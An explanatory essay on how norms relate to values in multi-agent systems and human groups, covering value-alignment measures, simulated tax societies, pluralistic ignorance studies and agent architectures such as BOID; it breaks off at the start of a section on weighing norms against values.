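Parents who insist on stopping at the kerb usually chose that rule to keep their children from getting hurt. Groups make many norms this way, starting from something they care about and looking for a rule that will achieve it. According to the instrumental view, the purpose of norms is to promote values. A norm is good, by a given value, if it leads to states that are better by that value.

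This view is about why a group should have a norm, which can differ from why anyone obeys it. The rule robot stops at red without valuing anything, but the park's managers can defend the rule by pointing out that it prevents collisions.

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) turned this view into a measure. It treats a norm as a change to the states that actions lead to. Under a 20 percent income tax, for example, payday adds only 80 percent of a worker's salary to their money, instead of all of it. To judge the tax by some value, one compares the states people reach with and without it.

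### The average gain along a path

A path is a series of moves from state to state. Let Prfᵥ(s, s′) be how much better state s′ is than state s by value v, on a scale from −1 to 1. The alignment of a norm n with v is the average gain per move over all the paths that n allows:

Algn(n, v) = Σₚ Σᵢ Prfᵥ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) / Σₚ length(p)

The first sum covers every path p, and the second covers every move on that path, from state sᵢ₋₁ to state sᵢ. A positive result means the norm tends to make things better according to that value, and a negative result means it tends to make them worse.

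*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) illustrates the formula with a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. In a similar example for the park, with invented numbers, a robot reaches two red lights. Its state can be clear (safety score 1), near miss (0.4) or collision (0), and it starts out clear. Stopping at a light leaves it clear, running one leads to a near miss, and then running the next leads to a collision. The gain from each move is the change in the safety score.

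| Path | Gain at the first light | Gain at the second light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop, run | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Run, stop | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Run, run | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Without a rule, all four paths are possible. Their gains add up to −1.6 over eight moves, an average of −0.2. The red-light rule allows only the first path, so its alignment with safety is 0. Sierra and colleagues call the difference between two such scores relative alignment, which here is 0.2 in favor of the rule.

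The rule scores zero even though it keeps the robot perfectly safe, because the formula measures improvement and the robot was already perfectly safe. A norm that left a dangerous crossing just as dangerous would also score zero, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing norms that start from the same state.

The third path also totals zero, although it includes a near miss. When each gain is the difference between two states' scores, the gains along a path add up to the last state's score minus the first's. A designer who cares about near misses themselves therefore has to record them in the later states.

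### Three taxes and four kinds of equality

Sierra and colleagues tried their measure on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 9 and the other earns nothing. They compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that took nothing from earnings of 0 or 3, took 3 from 6, and took 5 from 9. The simulated players chose at random among their available moves, and each comparison used 20,000 games of ten rounds.

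The value was equality, which the team defined in four ways. Under the strictest definition, a state is better if the players' total earnings are closer in relative terms. The progressive tax ranked first by this definition whenever one player always made the same move and the other varied. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the ratio between their earnings unchanged.

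Two milder definitions combine equality with the player's own gain, and by these the three norms usually tied. The fourth ranks states by the player's own gain regardless of equality, so it is hard to see why it counts as a definition of equality. By that definition, a player who always cooperated with an unpredictable partner did best with no tax and worst with the progressive tax. When both players chose at random, their earnings evened out anyway, and no norm beat the others by any definition.

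The same tax can therefore be the best or the worst norm for "equality", depending on how equality is defined and how people behave. Someone has to choose that definition before the calculation starts, because the formula cannot supply it.

### Designing taxes for a simulated society

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) use values both to grade existing norms and to search for new ones. They score only the state at the end of each path. This ranks norms in the same order as the earlier formula if gains are differences between scores and all paths have the same starting state and length.

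The society has 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. In each round, the agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5 percent, and the agents get it back. Ten agents always try to evade the tax but still receive their share of the fund. The agents are divided by wealth rank into five groups of 40.

Four norms govern each round. The first sets a tax rate for each wealth group, and the second sets what share of the fund each group receives. The third sets the chance of catching an evader, which cannot exceed one half, and the fourth sets the fine a caught evader pays on top of the tax. Together they contain twelve numbers that the search adjusts.

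Montes and Sierra scored two values from −1 to 1. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index of wealth. Fairness, which here means that evaders end up poor, is 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders in the poorest group. A genetic algorithm began with 100 random sets of norms, simulated the society under each, combined the numbers from the more successful sets into new sets, and repeated. Each score was an average over 500 simulated runs of ten rounds.

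| Norms | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes or fines | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Best for the two scores multiplied together | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Best for whichever score is lower | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that were best for equality tax every group at 20 to 35 percent and share the fund roughly evenly. Nearly everyone ends up with similar wealth, but evaders who escape detection keep slightly more than the rest. In a sample run, most of them finished as the richest in the society. Norms that are excellent by one value can therefore be bad by another.

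Unexpectedly, the norms that were best for fairness catch evaders about as often as the equality norms do (45 versus 44 percent) and fine them slightly less (56 versus 61 percent). But they take about 70 percent of the wealth of the two richest groups, where undetected evaders gather, and give the largest share of the fund to the middle group, which consists mostly of honest taxpayers. The poorest group pays almost nothing and receives almost nothing, so evaders who fall into it stay there. The honest people in that group stay there too, but their poverty does not affect the fairness score.

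Nobody would guess from reading these tax rates that they were meant to punish evasion. That supports testing norms by simulation, but it also shows how much depends on the scores, since a search will exploit anything they leave out. For instance, the equality score would be just as high if everyone were equally poor.

Montes and Sierra also used the Shapley value from game theory to measure how much each norm contributed, and found that the importance of a fine can depend on the value being promoted. A norm's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it, across all the orders in which the four norms could be added. The equality norms raised the equality score by 0.61 compared with no taxes or fines, and the tax rates accounted for 0.50 of that and the fine for only 0.01. In the set designed for fairness, the fine accounted for 0.42 of a total gain of 1.52.

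### Choosing from a list of proposals

Legislators often have many proposed norms but no simulation of the society. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for choosing among the proposals. The user states how strongly each norm supports each value, from −1 to 1, and ranks the values. The method assigns larger numbers to higher-ranked values, multiplies each number by the norm's support for that value, and adds the results. A solver then searches for the set of norms with the highest total, excluding sets that contain conflicting or redundant norms or that cost more than the budget. The user can also give weight to low cost and to including many of the proposals.

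In their example, an airport may let all passengers cross the border freely, or require passport registration or a form. Free crossing fully supports free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other norms do the reverse. Suppose free movement ranks higher and counts for 2, while safety counts for 1. Free crossing is then worth 2 − 1 = 1, and requiring a form is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the best choice is free crossing alone. Serramia and colleagues instead report free crossing combined with a form for either locals or visitors, which follows only if the calculation leaves out the demotions.

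With 5,000 candidate norms, the method's median solving time stayed under four minutes. Serramia and colleagues suggest using it for Parlement et Citoyens, a French website for public consultation on laws, which had collected 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017. But if the society has not ranked two values against each other, the method uses random numbers to decide which counts for more, so two runs on the same proposals may produce different recommendations.

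Montes and Sierra object that the method assumes the support rates without justifying them. In their view, a norm's effect on a value has to be determined from the norm's outcomes. Adding up the support rates also assumes that each norm contributes the same amount regardless of the others. In the tax society, the effect of collecting more from the rich depends on who receives the money. Addition is more reasonable for unrelated proposals, such as one on pensions and one on noise, than for the parts of a single tax system.

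### Finding out what a group values

All these methods need the group's values as an input. Sierra and colleagues mention the arithmetic average as a simple way to combine the preferences of several agents, or one agent's preferences based on several values. It has the advantage that combining each agent's values first and then the agents gives the same result as the reverse order.

With other methods, the order can change the result. Suppose two owners judge a new rule for the park. The first scores it 1 for safety and −1 for punctuality, and the second scores it −1 for safety and 1 for punctuality. If each owner's overall verdict is the lower of the two scores, both verdicts are −1 and so is their average. Averaging the owners' scores for each value first gives 0 for both safety and punctuality, so the lower score is also 0 and the rule is judged neutral even though both owners reject it.

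*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual process for combining people's values as identifying the relevant values, estimating each member's value system and then aggregating these into one. Its own method assumes that members largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it, and it looks for groups with similar weights instead of producing a single value system.

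The method learns from agents' comparisons of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what someone did. For each pair, an agent says which trajectory better serves each value and which it prefers overall. The program gives each trajectory a score, and the further one scores above the other, the higher the predicted chance that the agent prefers it. A lead of 1 point gives a 73 percent chance. The program alternates between assigning agents to the group that best predicts their answers and adjusting the scores and weights to fit those answers. Meanwhile, it learns how to act on each group's values and collects the agents' answers about the behaviour it is trying out.

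The researchers tested this on simulated agents whose weights they had set. In a firefighting task with 15 agents and five value systems, the program found four or five groups. The groups' value systems matched about 97 percent of the agents' overall preferences in comparisons kept back for testing. In a driving task with 28 agents and 14 value systems, it found four to six groups and matched about 91 percent. It was less successful at learning what "comfort" meant in the driving task, where it matched the agents' preferences in only about 75 percent of comparisons.

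These agents were designed to share one definition of each value. The method's main assumption would not hold for people who disagree about what equality is, for example over the four definitions in the prisoner's dilemma. The team had earlier applied its approach to real-world data, but only to single decisions, not to behaviour over many steps.

### Norms with equally good rivals

Some norms seem to serve no value better than their alternatives would. If the park has to choose between keeping right and keeping left, either rule would prevent the same collisions, so their relative alignment is zero. Safety is a reason to adopt one of them but not to prefer either. Serramia and colleagues allow for this by letting the user mark two norms as substitutes, such as registering a passport and filling in a form with the same information, so that the solver never picks both.

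A defender of the instrumental view can add that the two rules are equal only at the beginning. Once most robots keep right, switching to the left would cause collisions until every owner had changed the program, so keeping right scores higher. This is a good reply, and it fits the formula, which evaluates paths from the group's current state. But keeping right then has its advantage only because it is already in use. Safety is a reason for the park to keep the rule, but we need some of the park's history to explain why it has this rule instead of the other.

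### Averages that favour a few

An average can also favour a norm that few members value. Suppose ten firms use the park, and a proposed rule gives one firm's robots priority at every crossing. That firm scores the rule at 1, and the other nine score it at −0.1 each. The average is (1 − 0.9)/10 = 0.01, so the rule counts as slightly aligned with the group's values, although nine firms oppose it.

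The park could instead judge the rule by its lowest score, and would then reject it. Barez and Torr note that choosing a utilitarian or an egalitarian way of combining preferences can profoundly change the result. If the lowest score decides, a single firm with a small complaint could block a rule that greatly helped the other nine. Keeping several value systems apart, as the learning method does, at least shows who would lose from a rule, but it doesn't settle which single rule a crossing should have.

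In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani propose that citizens vote on how to balance competing values. In their version of the tax society, the government values equality, while most of the wealth groups have values of their own. For instance, the richest want as large a share of total wealth as possible, and the poorest want a low tax rate. A search finds a range of compromises in which no value can be better satisfied without another being less satisfied, and the citizens then vote on these.

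The idea is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each citizen votes according to a randomly chosen norm, such as how much of the fund goes to the citizen's own group, not a value. The winning norms also break the model's limits, since they set the share of evaders caught at 96 percent, although the maximum is 50 percent, and the payouts at 372 percent of the fund. The high scores that Riad and colleagues report therefore don't show that their norms improve on those of Montes and Sierra.

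### How many agents obey

The red-light rule scored 0 for alignment with safety, assuming every robot obeys it. The score falls to −0.032 if robots run a tenth of the red lights, and to −0.2, the same as having no rule, if they run half of them. A strict norm that many agents ignore can therefore promote a value less than a mild norm that nearly all of them follow.

Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that treating all moves as equally likely is unrealistic, and suggest giving less weight to improbable paths. This solves the problem if the designer can predict how agents will behave, but it makes a norm's degree of alignment with a value depend on the particular population. Montes and Sierra accept this, and expect the best norms for a society to depend on how its members make decisions and what proportion of them decide in each way.

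Their own agents make no such decisions. The ten evaders try to evade in every round, however large the fine, and the other 190 always pay. Such a simulation can show how a fine affects evaders' wealth, but not whether it would deter them, and deterrence is a common reason for having a fine.

Wider obedience to a norm can also make the remaining violations more harmful. Robots would probably approach every crossing in the park slowly if none of them obeyed the lights. If nine in ten obeyed, a robot with a green light might cross at full speed, and one that ran a red light could cause a worse collision. A designer would discover this only by simulating robots that adjust their speed to what they expect the others to do.

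## How norms and values diverge within one group

The designer of a norm can test it against the values it is meant to serve. The people who later live under it may have other values, or may keep it after it has stopped serving any. Even if every robot in the park stops at red, the managers can't tell from this compliance whether every owner supports the rule.

### Following and endorsing

Sileno and Zurek distinguish two ways an agent can be in line with a group's norms, and offer a test for each. The agent follows the norms if its behaviour fits them, and endorses them if they fit its values.

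An agent decides whether to follow a group's norms by comparing them with its own, which include its habits. Ideally, both sets of norms require, forbid and accept exactly the same acts. The match is nearly as good if the agent's own norms accept nothing that the group forbids and forbid nothing that the group requires. If either condition fails, the group's norms are unacceptable to the agent, most strongly if its own norms require something that the group forbids.

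The endorsement test sets a minimum score for each of the agent's values. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required act meets every minimum, weakly acceptable if it meets only some, and strongly unacceptable if it meets none. In an earlier example, stopping at a red light scored 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for punctuality. If the glass carrier's minimums are 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for punctuality, it fully endorses stopping. If the meal courier's are 0.5 and 0.6, it endorses stopping only weakly, because stopping is safe enough but too slow. A robot that valued only punctuality, with a minimum of 0.6, would not endorse stopping at all.

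Both tests are incomplete sketches. A robot with no rule of its own about red lights fails the first test even if it always stops to avoid a fine, so it is simpler to treat following a norm as complying with it. The second test ignores how important each value is, so an act that satisfies a trivial value but fails the most important one still counts as weakly acceptable.

### Five forms of divergence

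| Form | Example | Who follows the norm | Who endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One norm over unlike values | The glass carrier and the meal courier both stop at red | Everyone | Everyone, to different degrees |
| A norm that most members privately reject | No owner sends out robots at lunchtime, though most would like to | Everyone | A minority |
| A shared value with no norm to serve it | All the owners want fewer accidents in the loading bay, which has no rules | There is no norm to follow | Everyone would endorse a suitable one |
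| A norm that outlives the value it served | Robots still pause every hour to cool their batteries, but new batteries do not overheat | Everyone | Nobody who thinks about it |
| A norm copied without its value | A new firm copies code that slows robots beside a hedge, without knowing that children run out there | Everyone | The older firms |

People in a group commonly agree on a rule but not on the reasons for it, and this is often harmless. Their differences come out when somebody proposes a change, such as a longer red light. In *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, Yu, Opp and Rauhut (2014) simulated groups that want different things. Depending on the conditions, either two behaviours coexisted or one became the norm for everybody. The model can also produce unpopular norms.

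A shared value with no norm is easy to overlook because there is no rule to break. If only one owner slowed down in the loading bay, that owner would lose time and still risk being hit by the others.

In the battery example, the owners still value their batteries, but the pause no longer protects them. Sileno and Zurek mention this possibility when they argue that a group has to keep checking whether its norms are still appropriate.

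A member can end up with a norm but not the value behind it. People who learn from their own experience start with what hurts or pleases them and form habits from that. Newcomers to a group learn its norms first, and may learn only later which values they are meant to promote. The firm that copied the code has so far learned only the norm. If the gap in the hedge moves ten metres, the older firms will move their slow zone, but the new firm will have no reason to.

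The second form is the most puzzling, because the members who dislike the norm are numerous enough to get rid of it.

### Ten owners and a quiet hour

One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. The mistaken belief is a normative expectation, a belief about what others think one ought to do. The term "pluralistic ignorance" goes back to the psychologist Floyd Allport.

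Suppose ten owners use the park, and by custom none of them sends out robots between noon and one. Three like the quiet, and seven would rather make deliveries during that hour. Nobody wants to offend the rest, so each owner keeps the custom if they think at least five of the ten support it. All ten think eight do, so they all keep it, even though only three like it.

Eight is more than five, so all ten owners comply. Each then sees empty lanes at noon, as they would expect if eight owners supported the custom, so the behaviour caused by their mistaken belief seems to confirm it.

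The park's manager then polls the owners and announces that only three support the custom. The other seven stop complying because three is less than half the group. The three supporters also stop if they too comply only when at least half the group supports the custom. If they would comply regardless, compliance falls from ten to three. In both cases the norm collapses although nobody's values have changed.

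Without a poll, the custom can survive some open dissent. Suppose each owner who breaks it lowers the others' estimate of its support by one. After three breaches the estimate is five, and the remaining owners still comply. A fourth breach lowers it to four, and the rest stop complying.

How the news arrives can also matter. In this example, a private letter to each owner would work as well as an announcement, because owners respond only to how many support the custom. If they responded instead to how many they expected to *comply*, letters might fail. Each owner would know the true count but might think the others did not, and so expect them to stay in at noon.

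### Student drinking

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found pluralistic ignorance about alcohol in four studies of college students. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) summarise the results in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*. Students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how uniform other students' views were.

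In an earlier survey, Perkins and Berkowitz (1986) asked students to choose among five statements about drinking. Almost two-thirds personally agreed with the moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it does not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 percent chose either of the two more permissive statements as their own view, but over 60 percent chose one of them as the general attitude on campus.

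When people misjudge the norm in their group, their private attitudes can move towards the norm they imagine, which over time gives it some of the support they thought it already had. Prentice and Miller followed students over a semester and found this shift among the men but not the women.

Schroeder and Prentice tested whether correcting students' misjudgments of each other's comfort with drinking would change how much they drank. At the start of the academic year, 452 first-year students at Princeton attended either a discussion that presented evidence of these misjudgments or one about making responsible decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, a subsample answered a questionnaire, and those who had discussed the misjudgments reported drinking significantly less than the others.

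The discussion could have worked in two ways. Students might have concluded that their peers approved of less drinking than they had thought, and aimed for that lower level. Or they might have concluded that opinions varied, and felt less pressure to match any level. Schroeder and Prentice also measured how much students worried about what others thought of them, because if the second explanation is right, the effect should be largest among those who worry most. Their results favoured the second explanation. The quiet hour works slightly differently, because owners learn an exact number and compare it with a threshold.

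The evidence is limited because the students reported their own drinking. The trial also had no group without a discussion, because the university did not want to leave anyone out. It therefore shows only that one discussion worked better than the other.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied norms about wives working outside the home in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say over whether their wives take a job. In their 2018 national survey of young married Saudi men, only 4 percent had a wife who was working outside the home.

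Five hundred married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh took part in the main experiment. Each session brought together 30 men from the same area, who on average knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men could then earn money by guessing how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

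Half of the men, chosen at random, learned the true number. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. The researchers phoned them three to five months later. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women's work outside the home.

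| Outcome | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signs his wife up for the app | 23% | 32% |
| Wife has applied for a job outside the home, months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife has had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Job-seeker chooses the work outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Job-seeker turns up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The information raised sign-ups from 21 to about 33 percent among men who had guessed too low and made no difference among the others, as one would expect if it worked by correcting a mistake. The study was too small to show whether more wives had jobs by the time of the phone call.

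The quiet hour collapsed completely, but about two-thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. Real people have different thresholds, and some of the wives may not have wanted a job. A man can also underestimate support and still know that he is in the majority, for example if he guesses 20 out of 30 when the answer is 26. Pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense therefore probably affected fewer than three-quarters of the men.

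A majority of a group can hold a view that people believe only a minority holds. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) used a Gallup survey of 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, most men, and most of the whole population, supported women's freedom to work outside the home, but people underestimated this support. In Tanzania and Turkey, more than 80 percent of men supported it, but people believed that most men did not.

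Other respondents answered a second question about whether employers should give women priority for leadership positions. In South Africa, more than 90 percent of men said yes, but people thought only a minority would. In Canada, people overestimated support, believing that almost 70 percent of women favoured the policy when most did not, so misperception does not always exaggerate support for traditional views.

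These errors can arise even when no one hides an opinion. In the 60-country data, they arose mainly because people overestimated how many others held the less common view and exaggerated the differences between men and women. Silence may make the errors worse. In another Saudi survey, misperceptions were very small among men who often discussed women's work with male friends and relatives, and very large among those who rarely did.

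### Enforcing a norm one dislikes

If people follow a norm only because they misjudge what others think, the norm should be fragile, as in Hans Christian Andersen's story, where one child's remark ends the pretence about the emperor's clothes. To explain why some unpopular norms are sturdier, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) suggest in *The Emperor's Dilemma* that people who comply against their convictions worry about looking insincere, so they criticise others for not complying. In a witch hunt, for instance, accusing a neighbour is a way to prove one's own loyalty.

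Their simulation has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are believers, who always comply. The rest oppose the norm with a conviction S, a number between 0 and 0.38. Let *a* be the number of an agent's neighbours who press others to comply, and *b* the number who press them not to. An opponent complies if

(a − b)/8 > S

and also presses its own neighbours to comply if

(a − b)/8 > S + 0.125

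where 0.125 is the cost of enforcement. With nobody pressing the other way, three opponents would respond as follows:

| Opponent's conviction | One neighbour presses | Two press | Three press | Four press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Complies | Complies and enforces | Complies and enforces | Complies and enforces |
| 0.2 | Breaks the norm | Complies | Complies and enforces | Complies and enforces |
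| 0.3 | Breaks the norm | Breaks the norm | Complies | Complies and enforces |

Believers enforce the norm for a different reason: they want others to comply. A believer enforces it whenever more than an eighth of its neighbours are breaking it.

At the start, everyone acts on their own convictions and nobody enforces anything. Suppose three believers stand in a row. Each sees at least six of its eight neighbours breaking the norm, so all three start enforcing it. An opponent next to all three is under a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375, which is enough to make about two-thirds of opponents both comply and enforce. These opponents then put pressure on their own neighbours, and the norm spreads outwards. Once everyone near the believers complies, the believers can stop enforcing, because opponents now enforce the norm instead.

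Five believers grouped together could in this way make nearly all of the 995 opponents comply, but five scattered at random could not, because no opponent had enough of them nearby. Five believers also failed when every agent could see every other, since five enforcers out of 999 exert a pressure of only 0.005, and no opponent helps enforce the norm below 0.125. Adding a few random long-distance ties made cascades less likely, although such ties help news and diseases spread. An opponent needs pressure from several neighbours at once, and distant ties break up the clusters that supply it.

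More belief can weaken the norm. Centola and colleagues tried a version of their model in which opponents who enforced the norm could come to believe in it, and widespread compliance collapsed. Believers in the model enforce the norm only when they see violations, so the collapse probably happened because converts surrounded by compliant neighbours stopped enforcing it, and the remaining opponents no longer had a reason to comply.

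The ten owners were wrong about one another, but in the simulation the pressure is real, so this kind of norm would continue even if everyone knew how few people believed in it. Information did change behaviour at Princeton and in Riyadh, so the norms there must have rested at least partly on mistaken beliefs.

The simulation shows that a handful of believers could impose a norm on a reluctant population, but not how often this happens. It assumes that people enforce norms to look sincere, and Centola and colleagues concede that field evidence for this would be hard to get, because an observer cannot easily tell an impostor from a believer. The simulation also gives opponents weak convictions, so that even the most stubborn gives in when neighbours pressing for compliance outnumber those pressing against it by four. However, adding as many fanatical opponents as there were believers did not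 stop the cascades.

### One smoking ban, different populations

Legislators can also impose a norm on a group that has not adopted it. Louis XIII outlawed duelling in France in 1626, and he and Louis XIV even executed officers who took part. But duelling was central to the French military's social norms, and VoxEU uses the case to argue that new laws are often ineffective when they conflict with a group's norms.

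*No Smoking Here* (Dechesne and Dignum, 2011) simulates a café before and after a smoking ban, with three types of norm. Legal norms come from a governing body, social norms emerge among the people present, and private norms are standards that individuals have developed over their lives. Each agent gives priority to one type. Lawful agents obey the ban, social agents do whatever most people in the café prefer, and private agents follow their own judgement.

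In every population, each agent had a 50 percent chance of being in favour of smoking. Only the mix of lawful, social and private agents varied, but this was enough to reverse the ban's effect on customer numbers. When more than half of the agents were lawful, the café gained customers because non-smokers could count on clean air. When more than half were social, it typically lost customers. Some agents kept smoking, so non-smokers left because of the smoke and lawful agents left because nobody upheld the law. The remaining crowd would presumably be even more in favour of smoking, and the social agents would then follow it.

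Dechesne and Dignum interpret the three priorities as values about rules, namely compliance, conformity and consistency. Two societies could therefore share the same opinions about smoking but respond differently to a ban because they have different opinions about laws. In *No smoking here* (2013), Dechesne, Di Tosto and colleagues developed this work into two simulations that relate a society's values to its acceptance of the ban.

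BanBar, a model from the same line of research, uses values that relate more directly to smoking. The SEMIRA project report *Simulating the Emergent Impact of Regulations Across cultures* describes agents that value health, hedonism, individualism and equality. They also have four drives, including the need for nicotine and company. When two drives conflict, such as when a smoker's friends want to sit inside, the agent chooses according to how it ranks its values. Changing the agents' motivations significantly changed how the whole population behaved. But BanBar's agents do not reason about norms, so the model cannot show when a ban would override their values.

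Surveys offer some evidence that a population's attitudes affect how well it obeys a smoking ban. Before the bans, support was highest in Italy, lower in Portugal and lowest in the Netherlands. In 2009, 13 percent of respondents in Italy, 39 percent in Portugal and 87 percent in the Netherlands reported seeing people smoke inside a bar. Three countries are too few to prove much, and their laws differed. Dechesne and Dignum tried to test their model against Ireland and the Netherlands but could not get a clear result, because Ireland banned smoking completely while Dutch cafés could set up separate smoking areas.

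Laws can also influence attitudes. SEMIRA reports that strong support for the ban rose in all three countries after it took effect. Researchers who measured attitudes only afterwards might conclude that the law had matched people's attitudes from the start.

### Whether people mean what they profess

All the human evidence for divergence depends on what people say they think. If they misstate their views, many of them may support a norm that appears to lack support.

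The Saudi men might have told researchers what they thought researchers wanted to hear. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half of the men in their national survey a list experiment. Some men saw several contentious statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same list with the statement about women's work added. If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.8, the difference would imply 80 percent support for the added statement, without any individual revealing his opinion on it. The actual estimate was 80 percent, compared with 82 percent when researchers asked directly. A man who feared his neighbours' disapproval would also have had more reason to hide support than to invent it.

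A related worry is that people judge their neighbours' real opinions correctly but expect them to lie in surveys. To test this, the 60-country study asked some respondents how many others "would say" they agreed and the rest how many "would truly agree", and the answers hardly differed.

The objection is stronger against the research on drinking. A student who enjoys heavy drinking may want to appear moderate in a questionnaire, which would produce the same gap between "me" and "the average student". The later fall in drinking does not rule this out, because students who had just discussed their peers' misgivings might also have under-reported how much they drank. The Saudi job experiment, by contrast, used the company's own records of which women turned up for work.

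A list experiment also cannot detect self-deception. Centola and colleagues doubt that people always know their own beliefs, and someone who has misjudged their own values will give the same answer no matter how well a survey protects their privacy.

Even a sincere answer may reveal only one of a person's values. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women's work. But the patterns were markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. A man can sincerely believe that women should be free to work and still prefer that his own wife stay at home with the children. His choice of the gift card would then reflect another value, and he need not have feared his neighbours or lied about what he supports.

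## What an agent does when a norm and a value conflict

Someone who privately dislikes a park's quiet hour has to decide each day whether to observe it. A robot at a red light faces the same kind of choice when its owner's values favour going. Designers have four main procedures for making this choice: the agent can delete forbidden actions in advance, rank obligations and desires in a fixed order, weigh the norm against its values on one scale, or obey by default and override the norm in exceptional cases.

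Suppose a robot reaches a red light on three trips, each time with the only other robot far away. The table gives invented totals for how well stopping and going serve the owner's values, not counting the rule. It also shows which action each procedure would lead to.

| Delivery | Stop | Go | Forbidden actions deleted | Obligations first | Desires first | Penalty of 0.3 | Override if the gain exceeds 0.6 |
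|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parcel | 0.70 | 0.80 | Stops | Stops | Goes | Stops | Stops |
| Hot meal, running late | 0.50 | 0.90 | Stops | Stops | Goes | Goes | Stops |
| Blood for an emergency operation | 0.20 | 0.95 | Stops | Stops | Goes | Goes | Goes |

### Deleting forbidden actions

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes two designs that work like the rule robot. An agent built on NoA, a language and architecture for agents with norms, excludes any action that violates a norm it has adopted. NBDI agents filter one step earlier, by selecting only desires that comply with their norms.

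According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), NoA agents always comply with norms because they have no goals or values of their own that could conflict with them. Compliance can still conflict with people's values, since the blood arrives late. An extended version of NoA marks actions that violate norms so that the agent can deliberate about them.

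### A fixed order of priority

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, designed an agent that can want what it is forbidden to do. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a set of rules of the form "if a, then w". The agent starts with what it observes and builds up a set of statements:

1. It looks for rules whose "if" part is already in the set and whose "then" part does not contradict the set.
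2. It applies the one with the highest priority and adds the result.
3. It starts again with the larger set, and stops when no rule adds anything.

A rule cannot fire once the set contains the opposite of its conclusion, so when two rules conflict, only the conclusion of the one that fires first enters the set. A planner then works out how to achieve the final set.

The order of the four letters gives the agent's type. Beliefs have to come first, or the agent engages in wishful thinking. For example, an agent that wants a long holiday but can't get time off work would conclude that it is going on holiday. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) classifies the six remaining orders as social or selfish and as stable or unstable.

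| Order | Obligation against desire | What an earlier intention overrides |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Obligation wins (social) | Both (stable) |
| BIDO | Desire wins (selfish) | Both (stable) |
| BOID | Obligation wins (social) | Desires only |
| BDIO | Desire wins (selfish) | Obligations only |
| BODI | Obligation wins (social) | Neither (unstable) |
| BDOI | Desire wins (selfish) | Neither (unstable) |

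In one of Broersen and colleagues' examples, an agent intends to go to a conference, has to keep the cost down and would like a good hotel, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. A BIOD agent adds the flight, then the conference, then the obligation to keep the cost down. It now believes that it needs a cheap hotel, so it cannot add its desire for a good one. A BIDO agent adds the good hotel before it reaches the obligation, and they report that it then doesn't add the obligation. This follows only if the agent also believes that the flight and the good hotel together cost too much. Without that belief, it would add the obligation too, even though it could no longer meet it.

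Even a social agent can break a norm without wanting to. If a BIOD agent has already decided to go to the cinema and then learns that it ought to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. Intentions exist to keep an agent's behavior stable, but here that stability leads a social agent to act as a selfish one would.

A priority order is not enough to resolve some conflicts. Suppose Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and is obliged to warn Bob if he is going to let him down. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to warn him would make Al look unreliable, so Al should consider that risk before choosing a task. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of consequences and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues list six ways to select a set, including at random, and concede that all have drawbacks.

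A desire in BOID can be any want, such as a nap or a cigarette, and need not be a value. A designer could enter values as desires, but in all six agent types every rule of one kind comes before every rule of another. A social agent therefore cannot rank saving a life above a dress code and its own comfort below it, so the agent that puts obligations first stops even with the blood on board. Broersen and colleagues suggest attaching gains and losses to individual rules, but leave this for later work. The successor *BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) makes explicit how the agent reasons about which goals to adopt and which to put first.

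### Weighing and overriding

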